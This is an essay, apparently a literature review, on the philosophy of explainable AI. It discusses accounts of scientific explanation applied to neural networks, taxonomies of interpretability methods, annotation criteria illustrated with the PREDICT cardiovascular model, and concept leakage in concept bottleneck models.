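### What complexity does threaten

A radiologist who received the full list of a network's weights would not understand its output any better. Erasmus and colleagues would say that the radiologist has an explanation but does not understand it. Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires beyond an explanation. Michael Strevens holds that a person must grasp a correct explanation, and that grasping is a psychological state. Henk de Regt holds that the explanation must rest on a theory whose consequences the person can recognise without calculating them exactly. On either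 view, understanding depends partly on the person, and people can follow only a limited amount of information.

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Suppose an explanation of the classifier's output mentions a variable v, but nobody knows what v stands for. If researchers discover that v measures the white tissue in the image, they can rewrite the explanation in those terms. A model is interpretable if people can interpret explanations of it in this way. On this definition, a post-hoc method starts from an explanation that people can't follow and produces one that they can, rather than supplying an explanation where none existed.

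Pragmatists, who tie explanation to its audience, will object that a list of weights that no reader can understand explains nothing. Erasmus and colleagues reply that researchers can choose the account of explanation that suits their purpose without making that purpose part of what an explanation is. They add that understanding requires an explanation plus some further condition on the person, so someone can have an explanation and still lack understanding, as students often do. But a pragmatist would make that condition part of explanation itself. The reply shows that one can consistently separate explanation from understanding, but it doesn't show that pragmatists are wrong to join them.

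If someone replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, its categories would be meaningless, but anyone could still deduce each output from the weights. So if explanation is separate from understanding, "explainable" applies to every program that runs and cannot be a reason to prefer one model to another. Erasmus and colleagues can accept this, since they think most calls for explainable AI are really calls for understandable AI.

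### Is a list of weights a law?

Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that the thesis is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, and false if somebody must be able to write a true account of what produced it. His strongest argument relies on Hempel, who did not count a statement as a law if it was equivalent to a finite list of statements about particular things. A description of the classifier seems to be such a list, with one entry for each weight.

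*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) counts an explanation of a network as lawful if it appeals to general laws or universal principles about neural networks. An explanation that cites only the weights of one mammogram classifier does not meet this criterion.

One reply is that the weights define a function that gives an output for any image, including images that nobody has taken, whereas a finite list covers only the things on it. The function belongs to one particular network, but Galileo's law of falling bodies is similarly limited to one planet. The other reply is to treat the weights as particular facts instead of laws. The general premises would then be the rules by which any network of this type turns inputs into outputs, and the output could still be deduced. However, these rules are true by definition, and Hempel and Oppenheim wanted an explanans that observation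 could test. The main premise left to test is that the computer ran the program correctly, which is rarely what someone wants to know when they ask why the classifier chose "dense".

Páez also argues that nobody can verify a network's weights, because many different settings of them would perform equally well. This is a problem for someone who has to infer the weights from data, but a developer can read them in the file. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) observes that researchers know a network's weights exactly and can compute its output for any input, yet still do not understand the network. Páez therefore has to concede that the weights can be verified, except where a company keeps the file secret.

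His objections to the other accounts are more successful. Hempel designed statistical explanation for individual events, but Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain a rate of accuracy. Knowing that a model reliably recognises cats gives us reason to expect that it will recognise the next one, but does not explain how it does so. It is also unclear how details of a training procedure could be statistical laws. Páez considers the causal vocabulary an analogy, because the units of a network pass on numbers rather than physical quantities such as momentum. The chip running the network contains real causes, but he doubts that anyone could match them to the operations of the hidden layers.

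### The unificationist's answer

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya accepts the argument for all four accounts but points out that it omits Kitcher's. Complexity matters on Kitcher's account, because the best organisation of our beliefs derives many conclusions from few patterns. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation cover planets, projectiles and tides. The mammogram classifier covers only breast tissue, and a derivation of its output needs a premise for every weight. The derivation does well only on strictness, because its blanks for pixels can be filled only with numbers that represent pixels. Prasetya concludes that networks are not explainable in Kitcher's unificationist sense.

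Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation from a less unifying set of patterns is still an explanation, though it may add less to our understanding. This is hard to reconcile with Kitcher, who excluded derivations that use the spell or the shadow because they do not belong to the most unifying set. If a less unifying set were enough, the flagpole's shadow might explain the flagpole's height.

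They also argue that unification is a test of whole theories, and that AI research contains widely applicable patterns. Gradient descent, a procedure for adjusting weights during training, works for many kinds of model. The ResNet-18 design works both for sorting photographs into a thousand categories and for classifying mammograms. But these patterns help explain how networks learn, and the question was why the network classified this mammogram as dense.

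A better reply would be that the weights could fill the blanks in a single pattern for computing any network's output, just as the masses of the planets fill the blanks in Newton's pattern of argument without being part of the pattern. That would give few patterns and a wide range of conclusions, but each weight would remain a fact we simply have to accept. Prasetya leaves open that someone might derive the weights from a smaller set of principles, so his conclusion could change as the theory of neural networks improves. Both sides agree that "In what sense are AI systems explainable?" is a better question than whether they are.

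### Outputs as mathematical facts

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, agrees with Páez that a trained model is not, strictly speaking, a causal system. It is a mathematical function that can run on many different computers. If a chip fails during a calculation, the computer gives the wrong output for that model, and we can call the output wrong only if the model and the computer are different things. On this view, explaining an output is more like explaining a mathematical fact.

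This comparison does not support counting the list of weights as an explanation. Multiplying two long numbers by hand proves what their product is, but few mathematicians would say it explains anything. Deducing "dense" from the weights looks like the same sort of proof.

Buijsman instead explains an output by what it depends on. He keeps Woodward's idea that an explanation shows how things would have been different, but does not require the dependence to be causal. This idea is hard to apply in pure mathematics, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. But one can change a network's input and run it again, or change its training data and retrain it. For example, some face-recognition systems were far less accurate for people with darker skin. Their training data consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, and the gap shrank considerably when developers made the data more representative. The makeup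 of the training data therefore explains why the gap was so large, without reference to the network's weights.

However, an account of explanation without causes faces the flagpole problem again. One can run the lender's formula backwards and deduce from a score of −0.5 and a debt of 1 that the applicant's income is (−0.5 + 3 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1, but the score does not explain the income. Some philosophers have tried to rule out backward explanations by pointing out that many different inputs can produce the same output. Buijsman, drawing on work by Marc Lange, thinks this fails because a precise enough question can have a single answer in the backward direction too. Counterfactual methods, for instance, search for the one nearest input that would have produced a different output.

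Buijsman's own solution is to take the direction of explanation from the order of execution. Any computer that runs the lender's program must have the income before it can compute the score, and overwriting the score during the run would not change the income. This works, but it means he has to rely on causes again, since the direction now comes from the machines that run the model.

Other facts about models do not depend on the order of steps. Suppose more women than men carry a disease. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, except in special cases, any test that estimates a person's risk must have at least one of three faults: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, healthy people of one sex get higher estimates on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other. This theorem explains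 why engineers cannot remove all three faults, whatever weights they use. Buijsman therefore concludes that explanations of models get their direction from more than one source.

### Understanding as successful use

Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" for AI and aim directly at understanding, which he judges by what people can do. He draws on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that understanding something means being able to infer correctly what would happen if things were different. A student can know that carbon dioxide causes global warming, but needs some model of the greenhouse effect to understand the warming. The standard for success depends on the user and the task, so a developer and a patient may need quite different accounts of the same network.

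Researchers can test this kind of understanding. Páez describes an experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues tested whether people could identify the factor behind a system's advice and whether they could predict its advice in new situations. Rules helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice, and counterfactuals alone helped with neither. A list of weights would presumably do no better, even if the system's output can be deduced from it.

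Páez also drops the requirement that an explanation be true, partly because many claims about what would have happened are impossible to check. That is a good reason in climate science but a poor one for neural networks, since anyone with access to a network can change the input and see how the output changes. His own standard also depends on whether claims about outputs are true. A simplified account of a network may misdescribe how it works, but the predictions users make from it are either right or wrong.

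### Explanation by reasons

A city council that bans tall buildings might explain that it wants to protect local recreational facilities and believes the ban will do so. People don't examine the councillors' brains to explain the decision. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) thinks that a similar explanation is often enough for a machine. Networks are taking over decisions that people used to make, and human brains are no easier to follow than networks are, so he sees no general reason to demand more of the machine than of the council.

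Zerilli relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance: treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when this makes its behaviour easier to predict. People do this with chess computers. Zerilli applies it to a network that uses 80 inputs to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Its "beliefs" would include the facts about the prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training, such as that prisoners above a certain age with sufficiently serious offences are high-risk. Its "desire" would be to assign a risk score. If the network associated a sibling's conviction for union picketing with criminality, a prisoner who knew this could challenge the score without seeing the network's weights.

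Zerilli thinks such an explanation must be brief and predict the network's outputs much better than chance, but need not describe anything inside the network. Rudin's example of a surrogate that mentions race, although the model uses only age and criminal history, raises a problem for this view. Zerilli admits that citing race would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. Yet a defendant who wants to contest a score needs to know whether the model used race or other facts that correlate with it, and an explanation can be brief and predict well without showing which.

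Zerilli accepts that reasons are sometimes not enough. Engineers repairing a malfunction need to know how the system works. In other cases, people know the model's reason but still cannot judge it. For example, a model might predict that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. The likely cause is that doctors treat these patients more aggressively, so a hospital that relied on the prediction could give them less care than they need. To see the mistake, someone has to know how hospitals treat asthma patients, which neither the weights nor the model's "beliefs" would reveal.

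## How do interpretability frameworks classify methods?

Surveys, as Zhong describes them, mostly classify explanation methods as by design or post-hoc, local or global, and model-specific or model-agnostic. A local account covers one output, while a global account covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. A model-specific method works on one type of model, while a model-agnostic method works on anything that takes inputs and returns outputs. The lender's formula is a global account of the lender's decisions, and it is explainable by design. The statement that an income above 1.25 would have led to approval is local, and a post-hoc, model-agnostic method could find it by trying different incomes. These distinctions don't sort explanations by the question they answer, although in the pneumonia example the network's weights, its "beliefs" and the facts about hospital treatment answer different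 questions about one prediction.

### What the usual labels leave out

A model that is explainable by design may still be hard for a particular person to follow. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, illustrate this with decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Most people can follow a drawing of a small tree, but a drawing of a tree with thousands of branches explains little, even though both trees are classed as explainable by design. For the large tree, Sokol and Flach suggest having an algorithm search it for a similar case with a different outcome, which applies a post-hoc method to a by-design model. Even small trees can mislead. In research they cite, people without technical training took the question at the top of a tree to be about the most important input. Sokol and Flach therefore define explainability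 partly by the reasoning and background knowledge that a person brings to what the model reveals.

The label "local" does not specify how wide a range of cases an explanation covers. The income threshold of 1.25 holds only for applicants with a debt of 1, and an applicant with a debt of 2 would need an income above 2.75. Researchers can also combine many local attributions into a global summary, so the same method can be classified as either local or global.

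Whether a method is model-specific depends mostly on its implementation. SHAP, for example, is a feature attribution method that divides an output among the inputs by comparing predictions with and without each input. One version treats the model as a black box and another, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees, but both give users the same kind of score.

Some methods combine several operations. A recommender might compute SHAP scores to find the most influential inputs and then change those inputs until a different item ranks first. Labelling this method only "attribution" or only "counterfactual" would leave out how the SHAP scores guide the search for a counterfactual.

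### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, was responding to the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He distinguished three things that people might mean by calling a model transparent:

- **Simulatability:** a person could take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
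- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand how the training procedure behaves, and can prove, for example, that it reaches a unique solution.

The loan formula has all three properties if the lender fitted it with a standard method for linear models. A formula with 10,000 meaningful inputs would still be decomposable, but nobody could simulate it. A large decision tree is harder to classify because a person may be able to follow one path quickly without understanding the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

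A linear model can be less decomposable than a network because it often needs heavily processed inputs, which mean little to anyone, to match the accuracy a network achieves with raw data. Individual weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton concluded that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in what sense.

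He contrasted transparency with post-hoc explanations, such as generated text, visualisations and similar past cases, but described the division as useful rather than absolute. A post-hoc analysis may examine what a parameter does, which he counted as part of transparency.

### Two places where errors can enter

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, proposed three criteria for choosing an interpretation method. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the method captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the result gives a particular audience insight into the problem being studied. In genomics, for instance, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may want different interpretations of the same model, although these should be consistent with one another.

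An explanation can mislead because the model has low predictive accuracy or because the explanation has low descriptive accuracy. If a lender's model has learned a false pattern, even a perfect description of the model will give a wrong picture of borrowers. A surrogate that describes an accurate model badly will also give a wrong picture. Constraining a model's form can improve descriptive accuracy but make its predictions less accurate. A post-hoc method leaves the predictions unchanged, but its description may be inaccurate. Murdoch and colleagues add that nobody should interpret parts of a model that change when the training data change slightly.

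This definition of descriptive accuracy does not specify whether a description must match the model's outputs or its computation. Rudin's example of a surrogate that mentions race raises the same problem. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, a 2023 follow-up, ties descriptive accuracy to a model's inner workings and proposes three formal versions of it.

### Classifying by explanandum and explanans

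Erasmus and colleagues treat interpretation as moving from one explanation to another, and they classify interpretations by how the new explanation relates to the old one. An interpretation is partial if the explanandum stays the same, as when someone finds a shorter proof of the same result. It is total if the explanandum, the explanans and the link between them all change. For example, replacing an unexplained variable v with "white tissue" throughout an explanation is a total interpretation if the explanandum also mentions v.

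They also make "local" a relation between two explanations. One is local relative to another if it explains only part of what the other explains. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input, h(x) = |x|. The simpler function f(x) = x explains its outputs for positive inputs. This explanation is local but exact, so a local explanation need not be an approximation.

Interpretation by approximation replaces the network's function f with a simpler function g whose outputs are close to those of f. One measure of the difference is

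∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx.

LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs near one input, is local and approximate. Training a decision tree to imitate the whole network is global and approximate. A large enough tree can match the network as closely as one likes, and Erasmus and colleagues say that such a tree is in effect isomorphic to the network, the same process in a different form, rather than an approximation of it. But an ordinary tree's output changes in steps, so even a very close match to a smooth function is strictly still an approximation. In practice, trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large, and shrinking them makes them less accurate. An isomorphic account also doesn't guarantee understanding, since someone can understand an English sentence but not its translation into a language they don't know.

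Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, classifies explanations by what they explain and what they explain it with. He divides machine learning into five parts: the system in the world (S), the data sampled from it (D), the function from inputs to outputs (F), the model that computes this function (M) and the optimisation procedure that trains the model (O). F and M differ because F covers only which output goes with which input, whereas M includes the parameters and structure that produce it. An explanation's type is then

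explanans type → explanandum type.

The four readings of "Why was the loan refused?" differ in what has to be explained. The applicant's score of −0.5 is a single output, which can be explained using the model. The lender's general pattern of refusals belongs to F. The weight of −3 belongs to M, and explaining it requires D and O. Borrowers' failure to repay belongs to S.

Räz uses these types to refine Lipton's division. Someone who can read a model's weights but does not know how it was trained can use M in an explanation but not O. Someone who can only submit new data D′ and observe the outputs can give an explanation of type {D′, F} → F. The types also show that the claim that customers have no interest in a model's inner workings is ambiguous. A refused applicant may not want the model explained, but may still need an explanation of the refusal that draws on the model.

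Two questions of the same type can differ in their contrast. "Which inputs close to mine would have been approved?" is narrower than "Why was I refused rather than approved?" The first question also holds the lender's function fixed, so it leaves out whether the lender should have used a different one. Räz therefore recommends considering contrasts between models as well as between inputs. He also argues that some explanations need no contrast, because a full description of a simple enough function can answer the open question.

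### Following the evidence

Zhong's General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE), from October 2026, separately defines concepts that other authors put under one word. Data are interpretable if people can tell what the inputs mean, such as whether "debt" includes a mortgage. A model is interpretable if people can understand the structures that matter for their question. A result is explainable if someone can construct an account of it for a given question and audience. An explanation is interpretable if the recipient can understand it. A lender could meet the first three definitions and still send a letter that the applicant cannot understand. Post-hoc interpretability is the capacity to learn about a trained model through an additional method.

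Zhong breaks each method into operations and assigns each operation one of five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, carrying out post-hoc analysis, or assembling an account for the recipient. Reading a rule that the model uses counts as interpreting the model, while fitting a surrogate and reading a rule from it counts as post-hoc analysis, even if the two rules are identical. A single method can combine both roles. CBM-zero, for example, uses post-hoc analysis to map a trained network to recognisable concepts, and the user then interprets the converted model by reading how it gets from concepts to predictions.

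Each claim in an explanation also comes with a record of its source, assumptions and limitations, which lets readers spot missing evidence. A search may show that an income above 1.25 would change the decision, but telling an applicant how to get a loan also requires evidence that they can raise their income. When a language model explains its own answer, Zhong treats each statement as a candidate until another operation supports it.

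It is not yet clear whether other people would assign the same roles. Zhong classified the methods alone and compared GFGE with two other frameworks on only three hand-picked methods. Zhong recommends that at least two independent coders repeat the exercise.

### A plane for models in physics

In June 2026, Gambhir and colleagues proposed a framework that places models on a plane. One axis is how interpretable a model's structure is, and the other is how well the model can be explained in terms of scientific knowledge. Newton's theory of gravity scores high on both. A formula that cosmologists fitted to the density of dark matter haloes is interpretable, but nobody can say why the haloes have that shape. The corner for models that are explainable but not interpretable is almost empty.

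More interpretable models can usually represent fewer functions, and more explainable models can fit fewer kinds of data. For example, a table that stored every past loan would fit any lender's records perfectly, but it would contain nothing to explain beyond the stored entries and would give no prediction for a new applicant.

Elsewhere in explainable AI, a "surrogate" is a simple model that imitates an opaque network, as in LIME. Gambhir and colleagues use the word for almost the reverse, a fast and often opaque network that imitates a slow simulation based on known physics. Such a network is as explainable as the original simulation, provided that physicists know where the imitation is inaccurate.

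### Classifying the assumptions behind a method

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, classify methods by what their inventors assumed about explanations. Ontological assumptions concern whether an explanation exists independently of people, and epistemological assumptions concern how far people can know it. They arrive at four paradigms:

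- **Logical positivist:** the explanation exists, and people can obtain all of it by analysing the model.
- **Contemporary realist:** the explanation exists, but people can study it only from a particular standpoint or for a particular purpose.
- **Interpretive:** explanations exist only in human minds, so a good one fits human expectations.
- **Postmodern:** an output has no explanation by itself, only in comparison with something else.

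Small technical changes can move a method from one paradigm to another. Mattioli and colleagues compare four methods that produce heatmaps by working backwards through a network. Plain gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes with each input, are positivist. Grad-CAM is realist because its inventors tested whether it located objects in pictures. Layer-wise relevance propagation is interpretive because its inventors stipulated that an explanation splits the output into a sum of contributions, and judged the heatmaps largely by eye. Integrated Gradients is postmodern because it explains an output relative to a reference input.

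The loan formula shows how gradients differ from Integrated Gradients. For every applicant, the gradient is 2 for income and −3 for debt. If the reference is an applicant with income 2 and debt 1, who scores 1.5, the refused applicant scores 2 less. Integrated Gradients attributes that whole difference to income and none to debt.

The philosophical labels are less convincing than the technical comparison. Mattioli and colleagues base the labels mainly on how each method's original paper justified it, and they accept that later work may justify the same method differently. They also argue that scientists who use DeepLIFT, another method based on a reference, contradict their own assumption that individual outputs have explanations. But a scientist can report how an output differs from a reference output without denying that the output has its own explanation.

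### Five items, three classifications

The table applies three of the frameworks to the loan model, a local surrogate such as LIME, a counterfactual, a circuit and a concept bottleneck. A concept bottleneck is a network that must predict variables people recognise, such as "stable job", and then base its decision on them. Some entries follow from the frameworks' definitions rather than from examples in the papers. For instance, Mattioli and colleagues consider only deep learning, so the loan model takes their label for a neural network that adds up separate contributions from its inputs.

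| Item | Räz: explanans → explanandum | Zhong: main operations | Mattioli and colleagues: paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | M → one output | Read the model and record its output | Interpretive |
| Concept bottleneck | M → one output | Establish what the concepts mean, then read the model | Interpretive |
| Local surrogate | {D′, F} → F near one input | Query the model, then fit an approximation (post-hoc) | Contemporary realist |
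| Counterfactual | F → one output, with a contrast | Establish which inputs can change, search (post-hoc) and check the outputs | Contemporary realist |
| Circuit | M → F | Identify internal parts, then perhaps test them (post-hoc) | Contemporary realist |

Räz and Zhong separate circuit analysis from local surrogate methods such as LIME because finding a circuit requires looking inside the network, whereas LIME needs only inputs and outputs. Mattioli and colleagues group the two together because both are ways of studying something real from a limited standpoint. These classifications are compatible because the first sorts methods by the evidence they use and the second by their inventors' assumptions.

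The disagreement over the loan model is more serious. The model's weight of −3 on debt lowers the applicant's score whether or not anyone thinks about it, but calling the model interpretive implies that its explanation exists only in people's minds. The label fits the concept bottleneck better because people choose the concepts, though how the network uses them is still a fact about the network.

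The table omits the physics plane because the plane classifies models rather than methods. The plane can include the loan formula, which is a model, but not a counterfactual, which is only a tool for interpreting another model.

The frameworks also disagree about whether interpretation or explanation comes first, though much of the disagreement is about which step to call "interpretation". Gambhir and colleagues start with interpretation, whereas Erasmus and colleagues start with an explanation and interpret it. Palacio and colleagues define explanation as describing facts in a way that helps people understand them, and interpretation as assigning meaning to the result, such as agreeing that red on a heatmap means a high value. In Zhong's framework, an analyst interprets the evidence before explaining it, and the recipient then interprets the explanation.

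### Is a taxonomy a theory of explanation?

A taxonomy can serve some of the purposes of a theory of explanation. Räz's types show that an account of the weights does not answer a question about why people fail to repay. Zhong's records can show that a claim lacks evidence. Mattioli and colleagues think their analysis goes beyond taxonomy because it also shows which assumptions a method builds on or rejects. Räz raises the possibility of a "heterogeneous theory" of explanation, with a limited set of reasonable requests and a limited set of acceptable answers to each. Philosophers have not agreed on a single theory of scientific explanation either, so it may be unreasonable to expect one for AI.

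The objection is that a theory of explanation must distinguish accounts that explain from those that do not, and give the reason for the difference. Someone can deduce the refused applicant's income from the score, the debt and the formula, but the score does not explain the income. In Räz's scheme, this deduction counts as understanding the world with a model, because it uses F and an output to account for a fact about S. The type does not distinguish it from a genuine explanation. Räz accepts that a type does not determine an explanation, just as knowing that a mathematical function takes numbers to numbers does not identify the function. Zhong similarly warns that fitting a method into GFGE does not show that its explanations are correct, faithful or useful.

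Palacio and colleagues argue that the many separate categorisations have held back a unified theory. But their own definition is too permissive to provide one, because it counts descriptions that help someone understand a fact without explaining why it is so.

The case against seems right about the existing frameworks, but it does not rule out Räz's proposal. His types would need a standard for acceptable answers to each kind of question to become a theory, and he admits that nobody has yet identified the full sets of questions and answers. He supplies part of that standard for counterfactual questions, where an adequate answer must depend on where the model's boundary between refusal and approval actually lies, regardless of what the person asking wants to hear.

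## Does a model that is explainable by design explain itself?

The refusal follows from the lender's formula, but it also follows from the weights of an opaque network that refuses the same applicant, so the derivation test doesn't distinguish the two models. Unification doesn't help much either, because the formula needs far fewer premises than the network but covers only one lender's decisions.

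Intervention comes closer to distinguishing the formula from the network. Anyone can raise the debt in either model, run it again and look at the score. But each run of the network shows the effect of only one change for one applicant, whereas the formula shows that another unit of debt lowers every applicant's score by 3 points. One can extract the information Woodward asked for from the network's weights, but nobody can see it just by reading them.

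The formula and the network differ most clearly in whether anyone can say how each part contributes to the result. Every unit in the network performs an exact operation, but nobody can say how a given unit bears on the refusal, while a loan officer can say exactly how the debt term does. De Regt's condition for understanding, that a person can recognise consequences without calculating them exactly, also favours the formula. So transparent models have an advantage on accounts that require parts with a describable role, or a person who can use the description. Two groups of researchers have recently tried to make those requirements precise enough to check.

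### A hypothesis for every part

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation of a model as a representation of it in some language, for an audience and a purpose. A model is explainable if it has a representation that is accurate, that the audience can understand, and that serves the purpose. To show that a whole model is explainable, they divide it into pieces, explain each piece, and then explain how the pieces fit together.

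They draw the model as a graph in which nodes are operations and arrows carry numbers between them. An annotation pairs part of the graph with a hypothesis about what that part does and evidence that the hypothesis is true. For the loan formula, one hypothesis could be that each unit of debt lowers the score by 3, and the evidence would be the weight. Income would have its own annotation. These "leaf" annotations don't cover whether the model adds or multiplies the two contributions, so a "composition" annotation must include the hypothesis that the model sums them, adds 0.5 and approves scores above zero. A model meets the criterion if someone can give valid leaf annotations that cover every node and valid composition annotations for every combination, up to the model as a whole.

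The evidence can be a mathematical derivation. If part of a model computes β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ positive, a researcher can prove with calculus that the part's output is lowest at age 50. If the algebra is too complicated, the researcher can remove or vary the part and observe the effect. Some readers can understand the hypothesis without being able to assess the evidence, as when a patient understands that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart but can't evaluate the clinical trials. By this standard, feature attributions are not explanations by themselves, because they don't include a hypothesis about the model's behaviour, but they can be evidence for one.

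A regression with 10,000 inputs shows why the composition step matters. Each leaf annotation is as easy to write as the one for debt, but the obvious composition annotation, that all 10,000 contributions add up, shows only that the model is linear. An explanation might be more useful if it grouped the inputs into demographics, laboratory results and medications, and explained each group first. But if a program generated the inputs, there may be no meaningful groups to find. Merry and colleagues conclude that most regressions of this size are probably not explainable in any useful sense, even though every coefficient has a clear meaning.

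A sparse neural network might pass where the large regression fails. A dense network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections. Every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, so the structure doesn't show where one meaningful part ends and another begins. If each neuron fed only 3 of the next 16, the missing connections would suggest where to divide the network. The number of possible sets of connections is a less convincing argument against the dense network. There are 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, which is far too many to search, but a regression with 336 inputs has just as many, and nobody needs to search them to explain it.

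Merry and colleagues apply the criterion to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. Its developers fitted it to data on 401,752 patients. It uses 12 predictors and 3 interactions between them, with separate coefficients for women and men:

risk = 1 − S₀^exp(η)

Here η is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics, and S₀ is the probability that a patient with η = 0 goes five years without such disease (0.9832 for women and 0.9748 for men). Adding one unit to a predictor multiplies the rate of disease by the exponential of its coefficient. The coefficient for a woman's age is 0.0756, and exp(0.0756) is about 1.08, so each extra year raises the rate by about 8%. The full explanation has 12 leaf annotations, 4 composition annotations for clinical groups such as demographics and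 treatment, and one more for the whole model.

Merry and colleagues drafted the annotations with generative AI, checked them by hand and treat their readers as further verifiers. The annotations still contain mistakes. The smoking annotation puts former smokers' extra risk at 15–25%, but the evidence beneath it gives 9% for women and 8% for men. According to the diabetes annotation, the disease roughly doubles the rate for a woman aged 40 (a ratio of 2.04), but the coefficients listed with it give exp(0.544 + 0.0223 × 16.1), or about 2.47. The published explanation therefore fails the requirement that every annotation be valid, though this doesn't make PREDICT unexplainable, since anyone can correct the mistakes. They are also easy to spot because each claim has its evidence next to it.

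The annotation for blood pressure medication has a different problem. The model assigns a higher risk to patients who take the medication, by 40% for women and 34% for men. According to the annotation, this is because doctors prescribe it to people who are already at risk. That is very likely true and useful to a doctor, but it cannot be inferred from the coefficient. Merry and colleagues require evidence only about the model's behaviour, and accept that a model can be explainable and wrong about the world. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, the most useful part of the explanation comes from outside the model.

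Merry and colleagues offer their criterion as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it might still be explainable in another way. They also let the audience decide what counts as understandable. This matters because the large regression meets all the formal conditions once someone writes that its 10,000 contributions add up, and it fails only because people would learn nothing from that sentence.

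### Contributions that add up

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define interpretability relative to a particular kind of attribution. Their team at the company Guide Labs wanted to attribute a language model's output to concepts. Suppose that such a model is choosing its next word, and that the score for "goal" is the sum of contributions from two concepts, "sports" and "Italy", and a residual that belongs to no concept:

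1.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.4

The definition has five conditions:

- **Nativeness:** the variables in the attribution are part of the computation that produces the output. Here the model itself adds the three numbers.
- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts the effect of an intervention to within a chosen tolerance. Removing "sports" should lower the score by exactly 1.2, to 0.2.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for interventions of that kind, so its response is not a guess about an unfamiliar situation.
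- **Interpretation:** the description of each variable is accurate, so the variable labelled "sports" does encode sports.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the attribution reports the rest. Ignoring signs, the two concepts supply 1.7 of 2.0, or 85%.

The loan formula meets all five without a residual. Agreement is close to Woodward's idea of explanation, because it concerns what would happen if someone changed one factor and held the others fixed. Validity is stricter than anything Woodward requires, since he allows interventions that nobody could carry out.

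Exact agreement is easy to achieve in the Guide Labs model, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. If someone replaced "sports" and "Italy" with two arbitrary variables, the residual would change and the total would still be 1.4. Removing "sports" lowers the score only if the residual stays at −0.3. If the program recalculated the residual, the new value would be 0.9 and the score would not change. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a decomposition can be exact and still useless when the residual dominates. Whether the attribution explains anything therefore depends mostly on interpretation and coverage.

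### Concepts that carry more than their labels

Attributions to concepts build on the concept bottleneck, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. People have to label a concept such as "stable job" in the training data before a lender's network can learn to predict it from bank statements.

The label "stable job" is either yes or no, but the network's prediction is usually a number such as 0.83. During training, the network might learn to give 0.83 to people with stable jobs in one district and 0.91 to those elsewhere, and the final layer could use the difference. The decision would then depend partly on where applicants live, although a loan officer would see only "stable job". Researchers call this concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The attribution correctly predicts what happens when someone changes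 the variable, so nativeness, agreement and validity can all hold. The explanation still fails Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement of truth, because it describes the variable as "sports" when the output did not depend only on sports.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of leakage, task leakage, by the inequality

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's version of it, Y is the outcome, and I measures how much one variable reveals about another. The network's version of "stable job" leaks if it reveals more about repayment than knowing whether the applicant really has a stable job would. Leakage can occur even when the network predicts the concepts accurately.

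A model can have a low leakage score even when its concepts don't explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the outcome than the true ones did. The standard concept bottleneck scored 0.05, two variants scored about 0.10 and 0.11, and the fourth, ECBM, scored almost zero. But ECBM predicts the outcome from the image, not from its concepts. Its concepts leak almost nothing because the prediction doesn't depend on them, and for the same reason they can't explain it.

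*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used another test, retraining models after shuffling the concept labels among the training images so that the labels no longer carried information about the image or its class. If a model still classifies well, it must be getting its information some other way. One existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final layer used the exact values of the concept variables to predict the class. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

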